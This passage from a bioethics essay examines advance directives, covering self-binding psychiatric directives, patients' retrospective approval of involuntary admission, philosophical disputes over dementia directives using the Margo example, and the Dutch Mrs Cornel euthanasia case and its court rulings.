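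Services are now trying to repeat these results outside trials. *Implementing Advance Choice Documents as Part of Routine Mental Health Care* (Namasaba, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a South London health trust began offering the documents ahead of the new duties in the Mental Health Act 2025. The trust hired senior professionals to help patients write them, and by the time of the report patients had made 77 documents. Staff said that large caseloads left them too little time, and patients doubted that anyone would find or honour the document in a crisis. Namasaba and colleagues report that the trust closely followed the methods of the successful trials, but they give no figures for detentions, so it is too early to say whether the documents reduced them.

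All this is weak evidence about self-binding, because the trials measured success by how many compulsory admissions people avoided, and P wants a directive that would get him admitted. If he had joined the French trial with that directive and it had worked as intended, the researchers would have counted his compulsory admission as a failure. Stephenson and colleagues point out this mismatch, but readers of broader summaries could easily miss it. In *Psychiatric Advance Directives*, Roa Contreras, Miner and colleagues (2025) conclude that directives lower rates of involuntary hospitalization, and they use the term for every kind of crisis document, including self-binding ones.

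Self-binding might still reduce coercion overall if early admissions were shorter. Several of the Dutch and German interviewees expected this. A Dutch psychologist recalled a patient whose stay in hospital could double in length if she waited for medication. But the trials didn't test this. To do so, researchers would need to count days in hospital and the harms patients had hoped to avoid, such as debt, and ask patients afterwards whether they were glad someone had stepped in.

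### How many people approve afterwards

Many clinicians expect patients to be grateful in the end. *Coercion in psychiatric care* calls this the "thank you" test. If the patient had signed a Ulysses contract, later gratitude would amount to ratifying it.

The largest set of answers comes from *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* (McLaughlin, Giacco and Priebe, 2016), which analysed data on 2,030 involuntary patients in ten European countries. Three months after admission, researchers asked the patients to rate their admission from 0, "entirely wrong", to 10, "entirely right". Of the 1,353 people they reached, 62.6 percent gave a score above 5. The other 37.4 percent were neutral or thought the admission was wrong.

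The approval rate could be anywhere from 42 to 75 percent, depending on how the third of patients who gave no answer would have responded. Approval was lower among people whom staff had medicated by force, at 57.7 percent compared with 64.6 percent for the rest, and the difference remained after McLaughlin and colleagues adjusted for how ill people had been. This matters for Marijke, whose directive asks for medication as well as admission.

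Other studies give very different figures. *Psychiatric patients’ attitudes towards being hospitalized* describes an English study in which only 40 percent of the involuntary patients interviewed after a year thought their admission had been justified. *Coercion in psychiatric care* cites a review by Katsakou and colleagues that found rates from 33 to 81 percent. The range may be wide partly because some patients were saying that the admission was justified and others that the treatment had helped. A person can think the drugs worked and still believe that nobody had the right to impose them. *Coercion in psychiatric care* also cites a study in which about half of the committed patients said that they had been violated as a person during their care.

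Some of the 62.6 percent who gave approving answers may have agreed with their admission all along, so the figure is poor evidence that people come to accept treatment they had refused. *Psychiatric patients' attitudes towards being hospitalized* reports that nearly a third of involuntary patients in a Norwegian study said soon after arriving that they wanted to be in hospital. In an American study, about half said they needed to be there.

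These studies cover involuntary patients in general, and people who had asked for compulsion in advance might be more forgiving. A German patient interviewed by Potthoff and colleagues predicted that compulsory treatment under a directive would certainly feel different in retrospect, because "I wanted it". A Bipolar UK respondent gave more direct evidence. Looking back on their last detention, they agreed that staff should act on their well views, though they had seen it very differently at the time.

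### Whether approval can justify the treatment that produced it

*Retrospective views of psychiatric inpatients regaining mental capacity* (Owen et al., 2009) is the study that bears most directly on Ulysses contracts. It followed people admitted to three psychiatric wards at the Maudsley Hospital in London. Most of those who regained capacity approved of their treatment, even if staff had overridden their wishes at first, and they were more likely to approve than people who did not regain capacity.

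A defender of compulsory treatment would expect patients to approve of it afterwards if illness had been distorting their judgment, because once they can think clearly again, they see that the doctors were right. A sceptic would answer that the doctors changed the patients' minds before asking what they thought. If a hospital had a drug whose only effect was to make people grateful for having taken it, every patient would approve afterwards, but their approval would do nothing to justify giving it to them.

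The defender therefore needs a reason to trust the approving patient that doesn't depend on the approval, and the obvious candidate is capacity. The imaginary drug makes people grateful without improving their understanding of their situation, whereas treatment for mania can restore a person's ability to follow an argument or keep accounts. If a patient recovers these general abilities and then approves, the approval carries some weight.

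This works only if assessors can measure capacity without counting agreement as part of it, which is difficult. Incapacity in mania is so closely tied to lost insight that an assessor may conclude that a recovered patient who still denies having been ill hasn't regained capacity. If that happens often, some of the link between capacity and approval comes from how assessors classify people who disapprove.

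In a small Danish study, *Involuntay hospitalization for purpose of treatment*, Linstow and Urfer-Parnas (2025) interviewed nine patients with schizophrenia as they were leaving hospital. None thought their involuntary admission had been wholly necessary, and they believed that support in the community could have prevented it. They said they had been angry, stressed or entirely well, and not psychotic. Linstow and Urfer-Parnas discuss these views in relation to psychosis and lack of insight, which may well be part of the explanation. But if doctors count thanks as proof that they were right and attribute complaints to illness, the "thank you" test can never show that they were wrong.

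Evidence from untreated people makes it easier to tell whether treatment itself causes patients to approve of it. One of the German patients had been manic when colleagues tried and failed to have them committed. The patient "really destroyed a lot of things", and often wished afterwards that the attempt had succeeded. The compulsory treatment never happened, so it can't have produced that wish. If most people who come through an untreated episode feel the same way, it seems much more likely that treated patients' approval reflects sound judgment rather than an effect of the treatment.

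The survey respondent who values mania might be thankful to have been left alone, but might also have been thankful for treatment if doctors had imposed it. Approval would then follow either outcome, so it could not show which was better. The follow-up studies can't rule this out because they question only people who were detained. Researchers would need to compare those people with similar people who refused treatment and did not receive it.

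Self-binding directives have an advantage here over ordinary compulsion. P asked for early admission before anyone carried it out, so the treatment he was asking for did not create his wish for it. If he also approves afterwards, he has endorsed it both before and after the episode. Some twenty earlier admissions could already have shaped him by the time he made the request, but he made it while thinking of a flat he had lost and treatment he hated, and he had months at a time to reconsider.

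His later approval still wouldn't give the doctors permission, since they have to act before they know whether he will approve. They would need to rely on his request and on whether he had capacity when he refused. His response afterwards can show them whether he predicted his own reaction correctly, which is a better guide to the next episode than an average from ten countries. If he says, once he is well again, that early admission wasn't worth it, he should rewrite the directive, and his doctors should not attribute the complaint to his illness.

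## Dementia and the dispute over whose interests count

As a medical student, Andrew Firlik met Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. She painted the same picture every day, read her mystery novel in seemingly random order, and did not seem to remember people's names. Carter's *Advance Directives* (2022) reports that Firlik would not have expected such a life to be happy, yet he described Margo as "undeniably one of the happiest people" he had ever known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Dworkin, the defender of precedent autonomy, imagined that Margo, when well, had signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she ever developed dementia. If she then caught pneumonia, her carers could give her antibiotics, which would probably cure her, or follow the directive and let her die.

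Dworkin would follow the directive, and most of the later debate starts from his reasons. Margo is not a typical patient, since many people with Alzheimer's are often frightened or anxious, as Hawkins (2014) points out in *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*. But Margo's contentment makes the question clearer, because her carers can't say that they are sparing her suffering.

### Why Dworkin would let Margo die

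Half of the argument is about autonomy. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, Dworkin (1986) asks why anyone should respect a decision that seems bad for the person who makes it. On what he calls the evidentiary view, others should respect it because people generally know their own interests best. He finds this unconvincing because people also have a right to make choices that they think are against their interests. For example, some smokers wish they didn't smoke, and a patient may refuse treatment she needs because she thinks others need it more.

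He prefers the integrity view, which holds that autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives by their own character and convictions. Some people will do this badly or hardly at all, but the right to autonomy protects their capacity to do it.

On the evidentiary view, Margo's directive counts for little, since she was writing about a condition she had never been in. On the integrity view, she was deciding what kind of life she wanted to have led, which is the sort of decision that autonomy protects. Her present wishes don't have the same protection, because Dworkin thinks that a seriously demented person has lost the general capacity to run a life by a coherent set of values. This general capacity differs from the decision-specific capacity that doctors and courts assess. A patient might understand a choice between staying at home and moving into an institution and still lack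 the general capacity.

Dworkin therefore holds that the last decision Margo made while in charge of her life still stands, even if she now pleads for treatment. He admits that this is "austere". He accepts that her carers may be unable to refuse her, or may have good reasons not to, but thinks that treating her would still violate her autonomy. He also limits the right to people who made a decision with such circumstances in mind. If Margo had left no directive, her family could argue that she would have hated to live like this, but only as evidence about her interests, not as an appeal to her autonomy.

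Someone could accept all this and still think that death would be bad for Margo. In *Life's Dominion*, Dworkin argues that it would be good for her. As Hawkins and Carter reconstruct it, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People have experiential interests, which are interests in things they enjoy, and critical interests, which are interests in what makes their lives genuinely better, such as achievements and close relationships.
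2. Critical interests matter more to how well a life goes.
3. Margo can no longer think about her life as a whole, so she has no present view of her critical interests.
4. The critical interests she formed earlier are still hers, and others can satisfy them without her appreciating it.
5. One of them was an interest in not ending her life with dementia.
6. It is therefore better for her, overall, to die of the pneumonia.

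Dworkin compares the last stage of a life to the last scene of a play, which can affect the quality of the whole work. He thinks that a woman who has fought hopeless odds all her life may therefore be better off fighting death to the end, even when she is unconscious. But he concludes that Margo's autonomy and her best interests both require her carers to withhold the antibiotics.

### What matters to her now

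In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), Dresser argues that carers should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death if the patient can still enjoy life and take part in it. This rests on a view she set out in a 1986 article, quoted by Franklin-Hall, that what is good for an incompetent patient depends on that patient's physical and mental capacities. Dignity and privacy are part of most competent people's well-being, but Dresser called it "nonsense" to claim that they affect many patients with severe mental impairments. On this view, Margo has an interest in her painting but not in how her life story ends.

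Dresser also doubts that Margo could have known what she was refusing, and in *Advance Care Planning* lists barriers to informed choice and poor predictions of life with dementia among the reasons to limit such directives. Bae (2018), in *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives for Dementia Patients*, answers on Dworkin's behalf that carers should read a directive as a conditional. In Bae's version of the case, Margo wrote that her life would not be worth living without self-awareness and the ability to plan. Her carers should therefore check whether she still has these abilities, for instance by noting whether she recognizes herself in a mirror. They should treat her if she does, but if she has lost them, her happiness makes no difference, because she never gave unhappiness as her reason for refusing treatment.

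Cantor, the law professor who published his own directive, would presumably agree, since he foresaw that he might be living placidly and refused treatment anyway. A directive like his can't be faulted for ignorance. But Bae's reply doesn't refute Dresser's main claim. Even if Margo predicted her condition perfectly, it would still be an open question whether her old standard is the right one for judging how well her life is going now.

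Franklin-Hall gives an example that is harder for Dresser to answer. Mr Amato, who has Alzheimer's, lives fairly contentedly in a care home. His children discover that he has been walking around the common areas half undressed and has hardly any privacy in his room. The administrators tell them that he doesn't seem to mind, but they know that he used to think privacy and propriety essential to living with dignity. Many people would say that the children are upset for his sake. But if only what he can now appreciate matters, the home has done nothing against his interests, and his children are upset only on their own account.

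### Valuing without a view of one's whole life

In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, Jaworska (1999) accepts much of Dworkin's framework but denies that patients like Margo have stopped forming critical interests. Dworkin thinks forming one requires a view of one's life as a whole, but Jaworska thinks it requires only the ability to value something, which can remain after that view is lost. According to Carter, Jaworska distinguishes valuing from merely wanting by three features: people think their values are correct, their self-worth depends on those values, and they care about realizing them whether or not they experience the result.

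Suppose a man with dementia insists on helping to lay the tables at his day centre and is ashamed when he gets it wrong. He values being useful, even if he has no idea how this fits with the rest of his life. He may need someone to hand him the forks in the right order. Jaworska would say he can still be autonomous, because she thinks autonomy consists first of all in having values and convictions, which other people can help him act on.

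Jaworska's view can favour letting a patient die. One of her examples, which Franklin-Hall retells, is Mr O'Connor, a deeply religious man who had believed that withholding life-saving treatment was never acceptable. As Alzheimer's weakened his reasoning, most of his beliefs faded. He is now grieving for his wife and says that he is ready to die. If he is still capable of valuing, Jaworska would judge his interests by his present values, as she would for anyone whose values had changed. Dworkin's argument would favour treating him because of his earlier convictions.

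Carter suggests that Dworkin could reply by comparing dementia to a hallucinogenic drug. A person who expresses strange new values while on the drug would not want others to hold him to them afterwards. Dementia also alters the mind, so perhaps the values it produces are not genuine either. This reply seems too dismissive of the man at the day centre, whose wish to be useful may be lifelong.

Franklin-Hall has a better objection, which grants that people with dementia have real values. He asks why having some values now should cancel all the old ones. In his example, Ms Bell takes great joy in giving her family heirlooms to neighbours and friends, though keeping them in the family once meant a lot to her. At 85 she no longer cares about passing them on to her children but still cares about making people happy, so Jaworska would judge her interests by her present outlook alone. By 88 she understands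 even less and no longer cares about anything, so Jaworska would turn back to her former values. Passing on the heirlooms would therefore stop being in her interests at 85 and start again at 88.

Franklin-Hall would count both the patient's old value and her new one throughout. As in his account of Ulysses contracts, a value she can no longer understand because of illness is still hers, and he calls it an enduring interest. He quotes the philosopher Dennis McKerlie's remark that such a patient "did not change her mind, the disease changed her mind". When old and new values conflict, he suggests imagining the patient as she was just before her illness, observing her present self, sympathizing with what that self cares about, and knowing that she is about to take that self's place. Carers would then ask what the earlier self would want.

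This is a fair way to weigh the two outlooks, but it may not settle Margo's case. If the woman who wrote the directive could watch for a week and see how happy the painting made her, she might change her mind, or she might still ask to die.

### Whether an old wish can make death good for her

Hawkins's challenge to Dworkin is more radical, because she denies that past wishes help determine what is good for someone at any stage of dementia. Her example, a patient named Rupina, is a harder case than Margo. Rupina knew when she wrote her directive that some people with dementia are content, and she refused treatment simply because she didn't want her life to end that way. By the time she gets pneumonia, she is happy most of the time and has told her carers that she is afraid of dying.

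Hawkins first considers someone who changes her mind without being ill. Fariya spends years hoping to publish her poems, then decides to become a literary critic. Critics in her circle look down on colleagues who publish poetry, so a friend who got the old poems published would harm her, even though she once wanted this. Dworkin can explain this by saying that Fariya rejected her old ambition, whereas Rupina forgot hers. Hawkins therefore needs a reason to think that forgetting an ambition is enough to stop it from counting toward a person's interests.

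Her reason combines two claims. The first is that whatever is good for a person must be good for her at some particular time. The second, which Hawkins calls the non-alienness principle, is that something can be good in itself for a person at a given time only if she responds positively to it then, or would if she were aware of it. The principle allows that broccoli can be good for a child who hates it, because it keeps her healthy enough for the football she loves. It also allows for benefits that a person never finds out about. But Rupina would be aware that her carers were leaving her untreated, and she would be afraid. Letting her die would not spare her any later suffering either, so Hawkins concludes that it would not be good for her.

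On this view, it makes no difference whether Rupina rejected her old ideal or lost it to disease. Her past still helps predict what she will enjoy now. A former music teacher who no longer thinks of playing the piano might love it when someone sits her down at one, but she benefits because she enjoys it now.

Hawkins says she is discussing only welfare. Rupina's autonomy might still require her carers to follow the directive, which would bring back the conflict between autonomy and welfare that Dworkin thought he had removed.

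Franklin-Hall tests Hawkins's non-alienness principle on Jay, a man who abandoned his family and now longs for his daughter to forgive him. She forgives him and leaves a message telling him so. He understands it, but he is so ill that it only annoys him, and he dies before recovering. By that principle, her forgiveness did him no good. Yet if he had died without hearing the message, Hawkins could have said that her forgiveness was good for him, provided he would have welcomed it. Franklin-Hall thinks that in both versions the answer should depend on Jay's settled outlook, not on how wretched he felt that day.

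That seems right about Jay, but it doesn't yet show that Rupina's old wish still counts. Jay's wish for forgiveness is still part of him while he is ill, and he would express it if he felt better. Rupina would not object to dementia even on a better day, because the illness has removed the objection. To count the objection as hers, Franklin-Hall must rely on his claim that people keep the values they never had a chance to revise. Even then, he would weigh it against what she cares about now, and it might not outweigh her enjoyment of life and her fear of losing it.

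### Whether dementia spoils the life before it

Byers (2020), in *Eudaimonia and well-being*, looks at why defenders of these directives think living on with dementia is so bad. Cantor fears that dementia would "soil" the personality he has cultivated. The philosopher Jeff McMahan calls a final period of dementia "an excrescence dangling at the end" of a life, and thinks it can affect the meaning and value of the earlier years. David DeGrazia, another philosopher, sees it as a bad ending to the story by which a person understands herself. Byers finds the idea less explicit in Dworkin, but thinks all four undervalue the well-being of people with dementia.

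Byers accepts that some later events can change the value of what came before. A woman might discover that her partner of thirty years had led a double life throughout. Their life together was never what she took it to be, so she has lost something she thought she had. But dementia does not reveal that a person's marriage was a sham or her work worthless. She has lost the future she might have had, but her past is as good as it was.

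Dworkin could accept this and still argue, from his analogy between a life and a play, that a bad fifth act can make the play worse even though the first four may be as good as ever. The philosopher David Velleman, on whom Byers relies, holds that a good life is more than a sum of good moments. Most people would prefer a life that starts badly and improves to one that starts well and declines, even if the second contained more happy hours. Cantor's worry also still applies in part, because he cares about how others will remember him, and their memories of him can change.

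But Velleman treats the value of a life as a whole and the person's well-being from moment to moment as separate, and he does not think the first should override the second. Dworkin therefore has to explain why the shape of Margo's life should count for more than the years of contentment she may have left. Comparing her life to a play doesn't explain this, because an audience doesn't have to live through the last act. Byers claims only that nobody should assume in advance that present well-being counts for little, not that it must always take priority.

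### Asking what she authentically prefers

Carter tries to avoid choosing between autonomy and welfare by asking only what the patient would authentically prefer. In Carter's view, Dworkin already relies on an idea of authenticity, because he thinks Margo's real preferences are the ones that fit the character of her whole life. Carter doubts that people have such unified characters. At 18, Carter sang in a band and felt certain that life would be incomplete without a musical career, but later noticed how bad the music was and stopped caring. Carter also thinks people sometimes ought to break with their past, as a white supremacist should when shown evidence against his views.

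Carter instead adapts an account by the philosopher John Christman, on which a preference is authentic if the person would not deeply repudiate it on reflection. Margo can't reflect in this way, so her carers have to do it for her, using her behaviour and what she says. They should imagine Margo as she is now, but able to reflect. She is happy day after day and shows no sign of wanting to die, so they should conclude that she would stand by her contentment and reject the directive.

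A directive can still be decisive, depending on why the person wrote it. Margo might have refused resuscitation partly because it breaks ribs and seldom works in frail patients. If she still dislikes pain and risk, her carers should follow that refusal. If she refused a treatment because it was likely to leave her incontinent, they should assume she still minds incontinence, unless she has had accidents that didn't seem to bother her. Carter therefore wants people to record their reasons when they write a directive.

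This is useful advice, but the test is less neutral than it looks. Christman requires a person to be able to reflect free of "pathology", and Carter concedes that Christman probably didn't mean his account to cover people like Margo. Giving Margo the ability to reflect might also bring back her old concern about how her life ends. Carter replies that this doesn't matter, since Margo will never be without dementia. But she will also never be able to reflect as Carter imagines. Carter and Franklin-Hall both ask what an impossible Margo would say. Carter's version starts from her present contentment and Franklin-Hall's from the values she held before she became ill, so they may well give different answers.

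### Antibiotics and bingo

The dispute hardly arises in mild dementia. Dworkin thinks people whose choices are reasonably stable and in character keep their right to autonomy, and his critics give present wishes at least as much weight as he does. The positions diverge as dementia gets worse. Dworkin says he is writing about the final stage, but Hawkins points out that Dworkin's examples look more like the middle stage. This matters because Jaworska's patients, who still value things, are also at the middle stage.

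The positions also differ over how much a directive should control. Suppose Margo had asked the staff to keep her away from bingo, which she considered undignified, and bingo is now the high point of her week.

| | Antibiotics in moderate dementia | Antibiotics in severe dementia | Bingo in moderate dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dworkin | Withhold them | Withhold them | Keep her away, if this was a considered decision about her dignity |
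| Dresser | Give them | Give them if she can still enjoy and take part in life | Let her play |
| Jaworska | Give them, if her present values favour living | Go by her former values once she can no longer value anything | Let her play |
| Hawkins | Good for her, though autonomy may require otherwise | Depends on how she responds to her life by then | Good for her, with the same proviso |
| Byers | Her contentment counts in its own right | Any contentment she has still counts | Her pleasure counts in its own right |
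| Carter | Give them | Go by any settled disposition she still shows, otherwise by the directive | Let her play |
| Franklin-Hall | Weigh her old values against her present concerns | Old values still count, with fewer present concerns against them | Weigh her old idea of dignity against her enjoyment |

Most people would probably let Margo play bingo, but Dworkin's argument makes this hard to justify. If dignity is a critical interest and critical interests outrank enjoyment, the staff should turn her away every week. He could reply that hardly anyone feels that strongly about bingo, but some people care intensely about not looking foolish. Franklin-Hall finds it implausible that the smallest gain in a critical interest should matter more than avoiding intense and prolonged pain. Once Dworkin's defenders admit that enjoyment can sometimes outweigh critical interests, they need to explain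 why it should do so when she wants to play bingo but not when her life is at stake, since she would lose far more by dying.

Franklin-Hall also asks why she disliked the game. If it bored her, her objection lapses now that it doesn't, but if she thought it beneath her, the objection may endure. The same question applies to the vegetarian who begins to crave meat, a stock example that Gillett mentions in *Advance decisions in dementia*. A woman who avoided meat because she disliked the taste has no reason to refuse it now, but one who thought it wrong to kill animals might have an enduring interest in not eating them.

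Gillett argues that people with dementia may keep some right to autonomy in the present, and that Dworkin exaggerates how far past decisions apply. The usual practice of assessing capacity separately for each decision offers a way to apply Gillett's view. Margo may understand bingo well enough to choose it, even if she can't weigh up whether to take antibiotics. Dworkin can't draw this distinction, because his general capacity for running a life covers both decisions or neither.

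### The author of the directive does not return

Margo's dementia is permanent, so the woman who signed her directive will not return, whereas P's manic episodes last a few months, after which he is again the man who asked for early admission.

Dworkin's main example, the deranged Jehovah's Witness who asks for blood, does not account for this difference. If doctors give the man a transfusion, he will recover and be appalled. Dworkin asks whether the reason to withhold it is the man's lost capacity or his future regret. He then imagines that the man is competent when he asks, but will be just as appalled tomorrow. Dworkin would give the transfusion in that case, so he concludes that the reason for withholding it in the first case is the lost capacity.

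The comparison shows that future regret is not enough to justify overruling someone, but not that regret is irrelevant when capacity is missing. To test that, Dworkin would need a third patient, who is deranged and will never recover, but that patient is Margo, whose case is the one in dispute. Someone could consistently withhold blood from the deranged Witness, because he will have to live with what the doctors did, and still give Margo the antibiotics.

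Carter defends this position by arguing that carers should ask what a person would think without delirium or craving because those states pass, but should take Margo as she is because dementia doesn't. This reasoning would have an odd consequence if doctors expected to restore Margo's mind next year. Her contentment would then be temporary, like delirium, and carers applying Carter's test might have to give more weight to what she thought before. But the directive would also lose much of its point, since she wrote it to avoid ending her life with dementia and would probably want treatment if she could get better.

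Recovery also lets P approve what his doctors did or tell them they were wrong. Margo cannot do this, and nobody can do it for her, even if her relatives approve of the decision. If her carers follow the directive, she dies. If they treat her, she may be pleased to be alive, but she can no longer compare her life now with what she feared when she signed.

Her carers also can't undo the mistake of wrongly withholding antibiotics, whereas if they wrongly give them, they can follow the directive the next time she has an infection. Dworkin would say that the harm has already begun, because they are prolonging the kind of life she asked them not to prolong.

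## Identity, foresight and resistance in directives for dementia

A philosopher invented Margo's directive, but in 2016 a Dutch geriatrician, Marinou Arends, acted on a real one. It asked for euthanasia, and Arends used drugs to end the life of the patient, a 74-year-old woman with advanced Alzheimer's disease. *On the Authority of Advance Directives for People with Severe Dementia* (Wijsbek and Nys, 2022) calls her Mrs Cornel and uses her case to separate three questions: whether she was still the person who wrote the directive, whether that person could have foreseen her later life, and whether the directive had authority over what she later said and did.

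### The case of Mrs Cornel

Mrs Cornel knew dementia well from her own family. Her mother had spent twelve years in a nursing home with it, and two of her brothers had died of Alzheimer's. After her own diagnosis in 2012, she wrote that she wanted euthanasia when she could no longer live at home with her husband, and definitely did not want to go into an institution. She also signed a standard clause accepting that a doctor might act on a request she might have changed her mind about had she been "fully conscious".

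The timing she asked for was less clear. In Wijsbek and Nys's translation, the 2012 version requested euthanasia while she was "still passably conscious". The Dutch phrase, which the jurist Pans (2022) quotes in a summary of the case, is closer to "still somewhat competent to decide". In 2015 she changed the sentence to ask for euthanasia "when I deem the time is right". Read literally, both versions describe a time when she could still judge for herself, and she let that time pass. Wijsbek and Nys's explanation is that when she first wrote the directive, the Royal Dutch Medical Association still required patients to confirm their wish just before the doctor gave the drugs, and a geriatrician had told her so.

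By early 2016 Mrs Cornel could no longer get the care she needed at home, and in March she entered a nursing home. She had been a teacher, and she mistook the other residents for pupils. She gave them tasks, grew agitated when they disobeyed, and hit and bit staff who stepped in. At night she banged on doors looking for her husband. She told the staff about twenty times a day that she wanted to die. But Arends asked her three times whether to help her die, and Mrs Cornel never said yes. Once she looked bewildered and said that this would be going too far.

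After observing Mrs Cornel for a month, Arends consulted two independent doctors, the care team and the family. They all agreed that Mrs Cornel was suffering unbearably, that she lacked capacity, and that her situation met the conditions in the directive. On the morning of the euthanasia, Arends slipped a sedative into Mrs Cornel's coffee without telling her what would happen, and later injected a second dose. As Arends was injecting the next drug, Mrs Cornel half rose. Her son-in-law gently laid her back, and Arends injected the rest. Arends wrote in her report that the patient had resisted physically. She later said that it could just as well have been a shock reaction, and an anaesthetist confirmed her view that the movement was a reflex.

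Ending someone's life at their request is a crime in the Netherlands, with a maximum sentence of twelve years, unless a doctor does it and meets the conditions in the Euthanasia Act of 2002. In 2019 Arends became the first doctor to stand trial for allegedly breaking that Act. The district court in The Hague cleared her. It found that doctors have no legal duty to confirm an earlier request with a patient who lacks capacity, and thought such a duty would be unreasonable.

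The Supreme Court upheld the decision in April 2020. The Dutch Supreme Court (2020) explains in its English summary that the written request must specifically cover the situation in which advanced dementia has left the patient unable to express their will. Doctors may interpret the request using other evidence of what the patient intended, so an imprecisely worded request can still be valid. The patient must be suffering unbearably, but dementia alone can cause such suffering. The doctor should consult two independent colleagues instead of the usual one, and may give a sedative beforehand if the patient might behave unpredictably.

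These rules permit a doctor to act but don't require it. Kollisch, Santulli and Bernat (2021), in *The Limits of Advance Directives in Maintaining Autonomy*, report that 60 percent of Dutch people surveyed think euthanasia by advance directive should be available for dementia, while fewer than a quarter of doctors are willing to perform it. About four hundred Dutch doctors signed a public protest against the practice. Many people who write such a directive may therefore never find a doctor willing to carry it out.

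### Whether she was still the same person

If dementia had turned Mrs Cornel into someone else, her directive was a request to kill another woman. Parfit's account of survival, which the young nobleman's wife might use to treat her husband as a later self, seems to imply that it had. The account rests on psychological connections, and Mrs Cornel had almost no memories linking her to the woman who signed the directive. Wijsbek and Nys conclude that if personal identity requires a sufficiently strong psychological connection, she was no longer the same person.

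The philosopher Allen Buchanan argued in 1988 for a low threshold of psychological connection, so that a person survives even great psychological change. A high threshold would undermine much more than advance directives, since a debtor whose character had changed could disown his debts, and a prisoner could claim that somebody else had committed his crime. Buchanan added that brain damage severe enough to push someone below a low threshold would probably also destroy the abilities that make a being a person at all. In that case, there would be no second person whose rights the directive could violate.

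Wijsbek and Nys also doubt that Mrs Cornel was still a person, in the sense of having enough autonomy, rationality and memory. But they think she was obviously still Mrs Cornel. A human being exists before becoming a person and can go on living after ceasing to be one, for example in a permanent vegetative state. If human beings were essentially persons, then whenever dementia stopped someone being a person, a new human being would come into existence without being born. They therefore identify Mrs Cornel with the living human being, whose future she had worried about when she wrote the directive.

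This answers the claim that she was disposing of a stranger's life. It doesn't show that she had the authority to dispose of her own in this way, because someone can be the same human being for eighty years without having the right to bind herself on every matter. The argument also doesn't depend on the harsh claim that she was no longer a person. She hurried away ashamed when staff found that she had soiled another resident's floor, and Jaworska might take her shame as a sign that she still valued something.

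Kollisch and colleagues regard a patient with advanced dementia as the same person in both law and philosophy, and think any point chosen as the end of the patient's identity would be arbitrary. Most families see it in much the same way. A daughter says that her mother is losing her memory, not that her mother has become someone else. On this view, one self disintegrates and no other replaces it. Much of Mrs Cornel's behaviour fits this description, since she was still trying to keep order in a classroom and looking for her husband. Margo fits it less well, because her daily painting seems to be a new pleasure rather than what remains of an old one.

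McMahan agrees that the individual survives as long as the brain can still support consciousness, but thinks that survival alone matters less than people assume. As Byers explains, McMahan holds that people have "time-relative interests", whose strength depends on how closely connected their mental life is over time. A patient with late-stage dementia is, in his words, "barely there at all". Someone in the early stages therefore has little self-interested reason to care what happens to the patient she will become.

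Even so, McMahan would follow a directive in the case of a woman with early Alzheimer's who has devoted her life to creative intellectual work, an example Ott (2009) discusses in *Personal Identity and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives*. She thinks living on with dementia would be degrading, but her life will be worth living while she stays competent. McMahan would carry out her directive later out of respect for the long and closely unified life she had led. Ott objects that this is inconsistent, because if the later patient is only weakly connected to the woman who signed the directive, it should lose authority to the same degree.

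McMahan could reply that the patient's connections to her own future are weak too, so she loses less by dying. He could add that people care about things that will never affect their experience, such as what happens to their bodies after death. But unlike a corpse, a patient can be frightened. Weak connections reduce both the patient's stake in living on and the author's claim to decide for her, so it is hard to see how they could settle the matter for either side. They also don't make present suffering matter less. Mrs Cornel's distress when her husband went home was just as bad for her even if she would not remember it.

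### Whether she could have foreseen her later life

People who fall ill often come to judge life by different standards, a change researchers call a response shift. Someone who thinks life in a wheelchair would be unbearable may find, after a year in one, that it suits her well enough, partly because she now cares about different things. Kollisch and colleagues note that older people are often content with a quality of life they once considered intolerable.

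Healthy people tend to overestimate how unhappy a serious illness would make them. In a study by Riis and colleagues (2005), 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people reported their mood repeatedly over a week. The researchers found no evidence that the patients were less happy, but the healthy participants thought they would be much less happy on dialysis than the patients actually were.

The philosopher L. A. Paul describes a deeper difficulty, which she calls transformative experience. Someone deciding whether to have a child wants to know how she would feel about being a parent, but becoming one will change her values, and she can't yet judge the choice by the values she will have then. According to Wijsbek and Nys, the philosopher Emily Walsh applies this idea to dementia. A woman may refuse to live on in a state where she spends her days watching *Teletubbies*, a television programme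 for toddlers, but once she has dementia she may enjoy it. If she wrote her directive because she expected to be miserable, she would then have based it on a mistaken prediction.

Wijsbek and Nys reply that people can learn much about dementia without having it. They can talk to relatives in the milder stages, watch how those in the later stages behave, and read novels about the disease. They should know that some patients are happy but many are not. Mrs Cornel had watched her mother decline for twelve years, and her fears came true.

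She is a favourable example, since few people see so much of a disease before developing it. Observation also has limits, which matter more for dementia than for parenthood because parents can describe what changed for them, while people with advanced dementia can't compare their lives with what they had expected. A visitor who sees a resident sitting silently in a chair may not be able to tell whether the resident is in despair, bored or content.

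A trial by Volandes and colleagues (2009) shows that people's choices about care in advanced dementia depend heavily on how they picture the condition. Two hundred people aged 65 or over heard a description of it, and about half also watched a two-minute video of a patient. Asked what care they would want in that condition, 64 percent of those who had only heard the description chose comfort care alone, compared with 86 percent of those who had also seen the video. Six weeks later, 29 percent of the first group had changed their minds, compared with 6 percent of the second. The video made choices much more stable, but it showed the patient from the outside, so viewers could have become more certain without becoming better at predicting how she felt.

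Over longer periods, treatment preferences are fairly stable. Auriemma and colleagues (2014) reviewed studies that asked people about end-of-life care more than once. In 17 of the 24 studies with usable figures, over 70 percent of preferences stayed the same. Seriously ill people changed their preferences less than healthy older people did, and refusals of treatment were generally more stable than requests for it. People who had already done some advance planning also had more stable preferences. But in many of these studies a substantial minority of preferences changed, so a directive signed ten years ago and never reviewed may not reflect what the person wanted when they lost capacity.

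The Dutch committees that review every euthanasia case consider a directive's age but set no expiry date. Their revised guidance, the Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie's *Inlegvel EuthanasieCode 2018 naar aanleiding van de arresten van de Hoge Raad*, gives more weight to a directive that the patient has updated or confirmed aloud, and usually more to one in the patient's own words than to a preprinted form. Mrs Cornel had renewed her request a year before her death and had added her own account of her mother's illness to the form.

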